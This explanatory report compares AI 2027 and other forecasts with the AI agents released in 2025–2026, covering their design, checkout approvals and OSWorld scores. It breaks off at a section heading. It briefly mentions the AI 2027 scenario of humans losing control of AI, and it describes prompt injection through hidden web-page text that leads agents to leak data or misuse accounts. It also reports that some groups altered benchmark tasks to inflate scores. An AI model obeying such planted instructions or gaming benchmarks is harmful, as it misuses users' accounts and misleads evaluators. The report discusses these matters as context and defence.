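# The unreliable personal agents predicted for 2025 and the AI agents that were deployed

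## What did AI 2027 and other scenarios predict about agents in 2025 and 2026?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a message, an agent works in a loop. Given a goal, the model picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, then uses the result to pick the next one. The loop ends when the model reports the task complete or hands control back to the user. Cognition, Anthropic and OpenAI released early agents in 2024 and the first months of 2025.

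Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario that describes AI progress period by period from mid-2025. In the later chapters, set in 2027, AI systems automate AI research and, in one of two endings, humans lose control of them. The opening chapters describe assistants that order food, agents that write code, and what customers pay for them.

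### The kinds of agent

A personal agent runs errands for an individual, such as booking, ordering, email and household paperwork. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing; a browser agent does this inside a web browser. The terms overlap because "personal" describes the agent's purpose and "computer-use" describes its method. An assistant that orders dinner by clicking through a restaurant's website is both, but one that orders through a direct software connection to the restaurant is only a personal agent. Assistants are often third-party agents, meaning that they come from a different company than the shop they use, as when an outside assistant orders on DoorDash, the American delivery service. The shop's owner may object to a third-party agent's access.

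A coding agent reads, changes, runs and tests code by itself. A research agent searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with sources. Coding has a large advantage over errands because the agent can run the program and check whether the tests pass, both during training and while it works. An agent that orders the wrong dinner gets no such signal until the food arrives. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and which produced AI 2027, gave easy automatic feedback on code as one reason its fictional leading company would build models that excel at AI research. Another reason was the large private codebases that such a company could train on.

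### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland, a forecaster, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material in a livelier style. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. They also planned to award prizes for the best rival scenarios.

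The AI 2027 team first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then wrote each later period on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because each period adds assumptions, the passages on agents in 2025 should be among the most reliable in the forecast.

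AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because for those two years it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It says events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. A note added to the site in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. That caveat applies to the later chapters and does less to excuse a wrong claim about 2025 or 2026.

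AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 is Agent-0, followed in 2026 by Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-1-mini. A fair comparison therefore sets these models against the best that any real company offered at the time.

### The claims about agents

The scenario divides 2026 into early, middle and late periods. On that pattern "mid-2025" means roughly May to August. For that period Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the following:

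1. Companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants. A user can ask one to order a burrito on DoorDash or to add up a month's expenses in a budget spreadsheet, and it asks for confirmation before it buys.
2. These assistants are more advanced than Operator, OpenAI's browser agent of early 2025, but struggle to get widespread use.
3. They score 65% on OSWorld, a test in which an agent carries out everyday tasks on a real computer desktop.
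4. Coding agents work more like employees than like assistants. They take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, make substantial code changes on their own and sometimes save hours or even days. They score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must fix real reported faults in open-source Python projects.
5. Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer a question.
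6. Agents are impressive in theory and in cherry-picked examples but unreliable in practice, and people who follow AI on Twitter trade stories of comically bungled tasks.
7. The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month.
8. Many companies find ways to fit agents into their work anyway.

For 2026 and the years around it they added these:

9. In early 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which is "more capable and reliable" than Agent-0.
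10. Agent-1 resembles a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it is bad at even simple tasks that unfold over a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before.
11. Agent-1 scores 80% on OSWorld.
12. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and which customers can more easily adapt to their own uses.
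13. Most people are at first reluctant to let an agent buy things unsupervised. Over the next few years it becomes normal to allow small purchases without approval, as agents grow more reliable and build up trust.

The claims about test scores, the half-hour of searching and prices can plainly turn out right or wrong. Others have no threshold. AI 2027 gives no number of users above which an assistant would count as widespread, or share of firms that would amount to "many companies". An online commenter, Thane (2025), thought the whole scenario read like the default predictions of well-informed circles. If so, its correct claims may deserve less credit.

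The scores are consistent with the descriptions. An agent that scores 65% on basic computer tasks fails about one in three, so complaints about bungled errands are to be expected. At 80% it still fails one in five. If a user assigns five such tasks and the failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 12% at the lower score and 33% at the higher one. Agent-1 could therefore be clearly more reliable than the agents of 2025 and still need a manager.

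AI 2027 forecasts that Agent-1 will score 80% on OSWorld, but its notes give two different human scores for comparison. A typical skilled non-expert scores 70% in the note on mid-2025 and 80% in the note on Agent-1, so Agent-1 is either better than such a person at using a desktop or only as good. The note on Agent-1 also has two forecast scores that matter more to later chapters of the story. One is 85% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which the AI Futures Project thought would match a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. The other is 1.3 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, which it equated with top human experts who have eight hours for a well-defined problem.

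AI 2027's price predictions assume that the most advanced systems will keep getting more expensive, while the cost of any given level of capability keeps falling by a factor of about 50 a year, a rate taken from the research group Epoch AI. The prediction that Agent-1-mini would be 10 times cheaper than Agent-1 is cautious by comparison. Agent-1-mini comes about nine months after Agent-1 in the story, and at Epoch's rate the price would fall by a factor of roughly 19 in that time.

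The prediction about small purchases, made in a footnote, has the least precise date. "The next few years", counted from mid-2025, extends to at least 2027 or 2028. Habits might begin to change by the end of 2026, but if they don't, that would not yet refute the prediction. The footnote is more specific about the cause, since it expects reliability to improve first and trust to grow as a result.

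The plot of AI 2027 also barely depends on personal agents. It depends mainly on coding agents. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research and uses Agent-1 internally, and by early 2026 it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. Outside the company, "savvy people" automate the routine parts of their jobs, and by late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. AI companies' revenues triple over 2025 and OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026, even without a mass market for agents that run errands. A wrong prediction about coding agents would therefore do much more damage to the later chapters than a wrong prediction about shopping assistants.

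### What already existed in April 2025

Each kind of agent in the mid-2025 chapter had a real predecessor when the scenario came out. OpenAI had released Operator in January 2025, at first only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a web browser and paused for the user's approval before submitting an order. DoorDash was among the companies OpenAI said it was working with at launch. Anthropic had released a computer-use feature to developers in October 2024, but ordinary customers could not buy it as an assistant. A developer's program sent screenshots to a Claude model, which returned mouse and keyboard commands.

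AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would "move towards functioning like Devin", an agent from the start-up Cognition that already took instructions through Slack. OpenAI had also added a research agent called deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025, and said it took five to thirty minutes per question.

| Expected for mid-2025 | Closest product in April 2025 | What remained to happen |
|---|---|---|
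| An assistant that orders food and asks before buying | Operator | Wider release and advertising |
| 65% on OSWorld | Operator, at 38% | A gain of 27 points |
| Coding agents that work like employees | Devin | Better results, and rivals of the same kind |
| Half an hour of web research per question | Deep research, five to thirty minutes | Nothing |
| Hundreds of dollars a month for the best performance | ChatGPT Pro at $200, Devin at $500 | Nothing |

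Much of the chapter therefore projected the conditions of spring 2025 a few months forward. The claims about price and research agents would hold if nothing changed. The predictions that could fail were the test scores, the judgement that better assistants would still find few users, and the claim that coding agents were beginning to transform programming.

AI 2027's OSWorld forecast was bold. A rise from 38% to 65% would close 27 of the 32 points between Operator and the 70% that AI 2027 gave for a skilled non-expert. That is between four and five points a month from Operator's release in January to the middle of the summer. AI 2027 then predicted another 15 points over about eight months, up to Agent-1 in early 2026, or roughly two a month. The slowdown seems sensible, since the remaining tasks are presumably the hard ones.

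### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo had used the same method once before, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 looks like* is a year-by-year story that partly follows the development of AI assistants. In the story's 2022, people dream of an assistant that can act on an instruction like "Buy me a USB stick" by searching, perhaps comparing prices and reviews, and making the purchase. He imagined this "smart buyer" skill as a "bureaucracy", his term for several calls to a language model that divide up a job and pass their results along. In 2023 people are hugely excited, but most of the applications do not work. In 2024 some of them begin to work, but the models get distracted, their notes to themselves turn into gibberish, and for most tasks nobody can yet get them to perform acceptably all the time.

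In the story, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" in 2026. Assistants work for "various serious economic tasks", new products multiply and the stock market booms, although growth in world output has not sped up. The assistants are possible because developers train language models on games, first the strategy game Diplomacy and then many others, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task.

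Kokotajlo has since assessed his own predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He called 2026 "the year of the AI assistant" and said that it was finally happening after years of talk. He conceded that he had been wrong about training. Companies trained agents on custom exercises in mathematics, coding and web research rather than on video games, which were expensive for models to process and brought in little revenue. He also told Collier that he had predicted agents for 2025 that use a computer and browse the internet on their own. But the 2025 entry in his 2021 text describes models that learn to pursue tasks "in a sort of agentic way" and does not mention browsing or computer use. The web-shopping assistant appears in the 2022 entry, as a dream.

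Alexander gave a more favorable verdict in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with a few exceptions such as the dates of American chip controls and of the first AI to beat humans at Diplomacy. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he had a reason to praise the earlier forecast, but it was still unusually accurate for something written in 2021. The two forecasts make nearly the same claim about agents in 2026. The 2021 forecast describes assistants that finally work, while AI 2027 describes a model that sells well but needs supervision, and adds numbers.

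### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April 2024, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* as he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that the models of 2024 were already clever but that simple handicaps kept them from being useful. He thought that removing these handicaps, which he called "unhobbling", would turn the chatbot into something more like a co-worker by 2027.

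Aschenbrenner listed three problems to fix. First, a model had no background on the company it worked for, like a new employee five minutes after arrival, and he thought very long inputs could supply that background. Second, it could not use a computer. He expected that models would soon use one as a person does, joining calls, reading shared documents and sending email. Third, it could not think for long. He calculated that if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or piece of a word) and works 40 hours a week, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of work, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. He argued that if a model could stay on track for that many tokens, the gain would be very large even if it became no cleverer per token.

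He called the product of all this the drop-in remote worker, an agent that a company takes on like a new employee. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software, and can go away for weeks and come back with a finished project. He pointed to Devin as an early glimpse but admitted that he did not know how well it worked in practice. He reported that GPT-4 scored about 2% alone and 14 to 23% with Devin's software around it on SWE-bench, the test from which SWE-bench Verified derives. He allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots".

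Aschenbrenner described the models that would come before the drop-in remote worker, though he set no scores for 2025 or 2026. These intermediate models, he wrote, would require "tons of schlep", his word for the tedious work of changing procedures and building connections before a business gets any value from them. A drop-in worker would need far less of it. He therefore thought that firms might still be integrating the intermediate models when the remote worker arrived, and that the economic value of AI could then jump. Agent-1 fits his description of an intermediate model. It can do a day's work if someone divides the work into small tasks, but it cannot work independently for a week.

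### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They compared AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that useful products lag behind new methods, and that adoption lags further because people and organisations have to change how they work. They expected the economic effects to spread over decades, even if models kept improving quickly on tests.

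All these forecasts are consistent with personal agents having few users in 2025, so low use that year can't show which is right. They differ on the reason for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly blame unreliability, so use and trust should rise as agents' scores do. Aschenbrenner blamed the work of integrating agents, which would keep adoption patchy until an agent arrives that needs hardly any integration. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect use to stay well behind capability even after agents have become good. 2026 is a better test if agents improved as much as AI 2027 predicted. For its account to hold, ordinary people would have to start using agents for more tasks and letting them spend small sums unsupervised.

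## What personal agents were released, and how do they work?

AI 2027's example of an errand was ordering a burrito on DoorDash. An agent can place that order through the website, as a customer would, or send it directly to the delivery company's software. Operator used only the website. Later agents combine both methods.

### Ordering dinner through the screen

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to have a chicken burrito delivered for under $20. The AI model decides what to do, but it can't move a mouse. It writes out the action it wants, and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness, carries the action out. A guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, lays out this exchange as a loop. For the burrito it would run roughly like this:

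1. The harness gives the model the request and a screenshot of the delivery site.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, for example to click the search box, type "burrito" and press Enter.
3. The harness performs them in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
4. The model reads the search results off the screenshot, picks a restaurant and works through the menu in the same way.
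5. When the site asks for a password, the agent hands the browser to the user, who logs in and hands it back.
6. Once the basket is full, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve the order.
7. The user types in the card details and the order goes through.
8. The model sees the confirmation page and requests no further action, which ends the loop.

The handovers in this example follow the design in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Users took over to log in, enter payment details and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and Operator took no screenshots of what they typed. It required users to watch while it worked on email and financial sites, and OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*, from spring 2025, describes the same arrangement for shoppers, in which Operator found the product and the customer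 checked the result and paid.

According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, the model behind Operator worked from the raw pixels of the screen, so it needed no special access to a site. Each new screenshot also gave the model a chance to correct its mistakes. If it had put two burritos in the basket by mistake, the next screenshot would show both, but the model still had to detect the error. Sending several actions at once was risky, because a pop-up that appeared after the first click could make the next clicks land in the wrong place.

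Some agents read the text of a page as well. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, had a text-based browser for simpler questions and a visual one for sites that require clicking. An agent can easily get a restaurant's opening hours from text, but it usually needs an image of the page to find a map pin or a button that has an icon and no label.

In either form, the agent reads whatever the page contains, including text a stranger put there. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, perhaps in invisible text, to make the agent leak private data or misuse an account. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions and monitored for them. It also cited the risk as one reason for requiring the user's confirmation before important actions.

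### Ordering through a connector

A connector is an interface that a company builds for software to use. The agent sends a request with named fields, such as the dish, the quantity and the address, and the service replies in the same format. The agent doesn't have to find a button on a web page or deal with a cookie banner covering it, and it gets an explicit reply that the order succeeded or failed.

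OpenAI tried this for shopping in September 2025 with a feature called Instant Checkout. The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* describes how it worked. The user tapped "Buy" in the chat and confirmed the order, shipping and payment. ChatGPT then sent the details to the merchant's system in a standard format OpenAI had developed with the payment company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order, charged the customer through its usual payment provider and shipped the goods.

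Connectors are limited because someone has to build one for each service, and each can do only what its builder allowed. Instant Checkout started with American sellers on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, and allowed only one item per purchase. OpenAI later moved away from this approach and in March 2026 relaunched shopping in ChatGPT around finding and comparing products, according to Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026).

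Connectors also differ in whether they let an agent change anything. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent could read a user's inbox or calendar through a connector, but to act on those services it had to use the browser, with the user logging in. By October 2026, an iCloud connector, now called a plugin, could update calendar events directly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

Working through the screen has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It gives an agent access to almost any shop without the shop's help, but a redesigned page can confuse the agent, and the shop's security systems may flag it as fraudulent. OpenAI acknowledged at Operator's launch that the agent had trouble with complicated interfaces such as calendars. A calendar is awkward to edit on a screen but simple to change through a connector, so it makes sense for an agent to have both.

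OpenAI's second attempt at payments, ChatGPT Wallet, is a mixture of this kind. It came out on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. The agent can use a shop's existing checkout. After the user approves the purchase, the card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. Shops don't need to build a new checkout, but Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that they still have to adjust, because many have tuned their systems to stop automated purchases. OpenAI warned that some would block its agents by accident or cancel legitimate orders. It asked sites to recognize Web Bot Auth, which lets bots sign their requests so that sites can tell who sent them.

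### From Operator to Muse

| Date | Product and maker | What it offered | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, OpenAI | Errands in a remote browser | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US |
| July 2025 | Comet, Perplexity | A web browser with an agent built in | Subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, OpenAI | Errands and office work on a virtual computer | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, except in the European Economic Area and Switzerland |
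| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, Anthropic | An extension that acts in the user's own browser | A test group of 1,000 Max subscribers |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI | A web browser with an agent mode | Mac users, with the agent for paying subscribers |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw (first called Clawdbot), Peter Steinberger | An open-source agent on the owner's computer | Anyone able to install it |
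| January 2026 | Claude Cowork, Anthropic | Work on files in a folder the user chooses | Max subscribers on a Mac |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, OpenAI | Long tasks across apps and files | ChatGPT users on the web, phones and desktop |
| By September 2026 | Muse, Meta | A personal agent for consumers | Meta's users at large |
| September 2026 | Dots, OpenAI | An always-on agent with its own cloud computer | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in some countries |

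ChatGPT agent is the closest match in time to the assistants AI 2027 predicted for mid-2025. It combined Operator's ability to click through websites with deep research's ability to search the web, and added a command line for running programs. OpenAI said it merged the two partly because many of the requests people made to Operator needed research more than clicking. The launch examples included buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four and turning an analysis of three competitors into slides. For personal use, OpenAI suggested having the agent plan and book a trip or a dinner party, or find a specialist and make an appointment. Users could interrupt the agent at any point with a new instruction, and it would continue without losing its progress.

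The other browser agents of 2025 differed from Operator mainly in whose browser they used. Operator ran in a remote browser, so the user had to log in to each site there. Comet, Claude for Chrome and Atlas work in the browser on the user's own computer, where the user is often already logged in to email, shops and a bank. This spares the user most of the handovers in step 5 above, but it also means a successful prompt injection could reach all of those accounts at once.

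In early 2026, agents spread from the browser to the rest of the computer. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote and released for free, became famous in January. Its owner installs it on a computer, connects it to an AI model of their choice and gives it instructions through a chat program such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Unlike Operator, which only responded to requests, it can also run on a schedule, check for things to do and message its owner unprompted. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February to work on personal agents.

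Anthropic released Claude Cowork the same January. Its design was more cautious, since the agent reads, edits and creates files in a folder the user picks. One of Anthropic's examples was turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, which is very close to the budgeting task in AI 2027. Cowork arrived about half a year after the scenario's date for such assistants, although ChatGPT agent could already edit spreadsheets in July 2025.

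OpenAI's next agent, ChatGPT Work, was for office work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents it as an agent that can work on a project for hours and deliver finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. It can also run a task on a schedule or in response to an event, such as updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, the product that best fit the scenario's mid-2025 chapter, although its functions survive in other products. Its old help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work for long tasks.

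Meta's Muse was the first of these agents to go straight to a mass audience, whereas OpenAI had started with its most expensive subscription. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that Meta offered Muse across its user base of billions and that the app topped the download charts in its first days. On 29 September, the day Dots launched, Meta also connected Muse to tools that small businesses use. Other entrants included Google, with Gemini Spark, and the start-up Instinct. Fried did not yet count Apple's revamped Siri as an agent.

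### How Dots work

OpenAI announced Dots, its personal agents, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Each user starts with one dot. The user names it, gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets limits on what it may do alone. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model. Users can reach their dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and since 28 October American Pro subscribers have also been able to exchange texts with it.

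Each dot browses and runs programs on its own virtual machine in a data center, so it keeps working when the user closes the laptop. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* stresses that a dot has no access to the laptop's files unless the user grants it. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, usually runs alongside whatever else its owner keeps on the same machine.

Dots can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and they use the browser for everything else. Tom's Guide describes how a dot might compare dinner prices by filling a basket at several delivery services, adding estimated tax and a tip, and sending the user the totals to choose from. This may be a better use of an agent than placing a single order, which a person could do in two minutes, because checking four services by hand takes a tedious 15 minutes.

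The larger change from 2025 is that an agent can now start work without being asked. Operator waited for a request, but a dot can also look through the user's connected apps in the background for things that need attention, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In this mode it has read-only access to the apps and can't send messages or control the user's browser or computer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can Work Towards Your Goals 24/7': OpenAI Introduces 'Always On' AI Agent*. The restriction makes sense for an agent that nobody is watching, because the worst result of a misread email should then be a bad suggestion.

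The user decides which actions the dot may take independently, which need approval each time, and which it may not take at all, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). For example, a user could let it label emails, make it ask before sending one, and forbid it to delete any. If an action in a scheduled task that uses connected apps needs approval, the task stops until the user has reviewed the action, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*.

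One of OpenAI's examples shows how the background mode and the approvals work together. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the store's price-match policy. Both steps only involve reading. It then asks the user and starts the refund request once the user agrees.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that only Pro subscribers could have Dots at first because the feature needs a lot of computing power and a small release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that efficiency gains then allowed OpenAI to add Dots to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December at no extra charge. On the same day, OpenAI opened Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland and brought Wallet to American Plus subscribers. Dots also became able to sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored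 in ChatGPT or the password manager 1Password, which removes another point at which Operator handed control back to the user. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) adds that a redesigned mobile app came with the expansion.

### Did companies advertise them as personal assistants?

AI 2027 predicted that advertisements in mid-2025 would emphasize the term "personal assistant". OpenAI never used the term in its launch announcements for Operator and ChatGPT agent. It called the products agents and described what they do. Journalists did use the term, as in *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, a newspaper story about ChatGPT agent archived by News Sniffer. Perplexity came closer to the predicted wording than OpenAI did, calling the agent in its browser the Comet Assistant.

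OpenAI adopted the term later. In its announcement of 2 December 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI called Dots "remarkably capable, proactive personal assistants" and gave the internet bill and the television as its first examples. The September launch had leaned more towards work. Its examples included fixing a software bug that a colleague mentions in Slack and preparing an unsent invoice, and Fried thought the first audience was mostly developers.

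The scenario was right about the kind of tasks agents would be offered for in 2025, when OpenAI was already offering to book people's travel and dinner parties. It deserves only modest credit for this, because Operator already ran such errands in April 2025. Its wording was about a year and a half early, at least for OpenAI.

### Do they check in before they buy?

The prediction that agents would ask users to confirm purchases was correct, although Operator already did this when the scenario came out. ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome also asked before buying anything, and Instant Checkout had the user confirm each step. OpenClaw is the main exception, because it is open-source and whoever installs it can change the rules.

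By the end of 2026, OpenAI had moved the approval check outside the model. Operator asked for approval because OpenAI had trained it to, and trained behavior can fail. OpenAI itself said that Operator "should" ask. Users had some further protection because they entered their card details themselves. With Wallet, the agent handles the payment, so OpenAI made the check separate from the model. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar method. The card network issues the substitute number only after that approval, so a model that fails to ask, or that a malicious page has tricked, has no number to pay with.

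That protection covers only payments through Wallet. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, and a dot can now sign in to a shop with a saved password. Whether it places an order there would presumably depend, as in 2025, on the model's training and the user's rules.

OpenAI has tried to make its agent ask users fewer questions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying in December that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time, though when Wallet launched even a $5 coffee reorder needed its own approval.

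## How did agents score on the computer-use test that AI 2027 named?

AI 2027 forecast that mid-2025 assistants would score 65% on OSWorld and that Agent-1 would score 80% in early 2026. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a forum post from summer 2025, argued that the two test scores in the mid-2025 chapter were the best check on its accuracy. On OSWorld, agents reached 65% one to three months late and 80% roughly on time.

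### How the test works

The test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 369 tasks on a computer that runs Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs like the Chrome browser, the email program Thunderbird and LibreOffice, a free counterpart to Microsoft Office. About a quarter of them need more than one program. Thirty are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and an agent passes these by reporting that it can't do them. Less than 3% of the tasks involve shopping, so OSWorld measures general skill with a computer much more than the ability to order dinner.

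One task resembles AI 2027's example of a budget spreadsheet. The user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. Xie and colleagues run the task on a virtual machine, which they can reset after each run. A setup program downloads the spreadsheet and pictures of receipts onto the machine, then opens the spreadsheet. The agent has to open each receipt, find the amount and enter it in the right place. When the agent declares the task done or runs out of steps, a script copies the spreadsheet off the machine and compares certain cells with those in a correct version.

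The script checks only the final state of the machine, so the agent can type the numbers, paste them or write a program to insert them. For a task to delete any cookies Amazon has saved, a different script searches the browser for cookies from amazon.com. The test has 134 such scripts, and an agent's score is its average over all the tasks.

For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had not used the software before. The students completed 72% of the tasks and took a median of just under two minutes per task. The best AI model at the time completed 12%.

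On 28 July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, the test's makers at the University of Hong Kong released a corrected edition called OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that about ten people had spent two months on some 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block bots or had changed their layout, and some scripts rejected correct answers. The team mostly repaired the scripts and reworded tasks only when it had to. It also offered to run other people's agents itself, because some groups had been altering tasks to get higher scores.

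AI 2027 made its forecast for the original edition of OSWorld, but the later results below are all for the corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. Scores on the two editions can't be converted exactly. OpenAI reported 38% for Operator on the original, but the same model scored at most 31% when XLANG Lab ran it on OSWorld-Verified with the lab's own harness.

### When did agents reach 65% and 80%?

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team has verified. The table lists the best of these results and Operator's original score. The last column assumes that AI 2027's forecast rises in a straight line from 65% in "mid-2025" to 80% in "early 2026", and takes the middle of those periods to be 1 July 2025 and 1 March 2026.

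| Date | Agent | Score | Attempts per task | AI 2027's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (original OSWorld) | 38% | – | 38% |
| 4 August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 1 | 67% |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 10 | 71% |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 1 | 75% |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 10 | 75% |
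| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 1 | 80% |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 1 | – |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 1 | – |

The best score of summer 2025 was therefore about four points below the forecast. It came from CoAct-1, a research system from Salesforce and two American universities that could write code as well as click. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44%, the highest among general-purpose models without such additions in XLANG Lab's tests that summer. AI 2027 described assistants that companies advertise to the public, so the gap may have been wider for agents that people could buy. But CoAct-1 beat Operator's score on the corrected edition by more than 29 points, and AI 2027 had forecast a gain of 27, so part of the shortfall may come from the change of edition.

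Agent S3, from the company Simular, was the first to pass 65%, but it did so by making ten attempts at each task and submitting the one it judged best. With one attempt per task, the same agent and model scored 62.6%. Testers can easily repeat a task by resetting the virtual machine, but someone who asks an assistant to order food wants the order placed only once. The single-attempt score of 66.0% in December is therefore a better match for what AI 2027 described.

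The same problem affects a figure that Epoch AI used to settle a forecasting survey. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which matches Agent S3's ten-attempt result of 11 December. The original figure is closer to what agents could do in a single attempt.

OpenAI's models may have been well behind at that point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog posted a comment with an answer from ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI's reported scores on OSWorld-Verified as 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, a model that was out by March 2026. This is weak evidence, but if the figures are right, OpenAI's general-purpose model was nearly 28 points below AI 2027's line in December and about five below it in March.

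How late the agents were depends on whether one counts from the middle of each forecast period or from its end.

| Threshold | Reached | After the middle of the period | After the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, ten attempts | 4 October 2025 | 3.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 65%, one attempt | 11 December 2025 | 5.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 80%, one attempt | 20 April 2026 | 1.6 months | 10 days early |

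The 80% result is uncertain because Holo3 passed the threshold by only 0.4 points, or one to two tasks, and its score is an average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. H Company built Holo3 specifically for using computers, whereas Agent-1 is a general-purpose model. Pointer Agent passed 80% more clearly in May, and by June a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 83.5%. A strict judge could therefore say that agents reached 80% one or two months after the forecast period ended. The official dates may be slightly late, though, because XLANG Lab must run an agent before it joins the verified list.

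Agents scored below AI 2027's forecast in the summer of 2025 but roughly matched it by the following spring, because progress sped up. The best single-attempt score rose by about five points between August and December and by another 14 in the four months to April. AI 2027 had predicted a steady rise of about two points a month.

### What does an OSWorld score measure?

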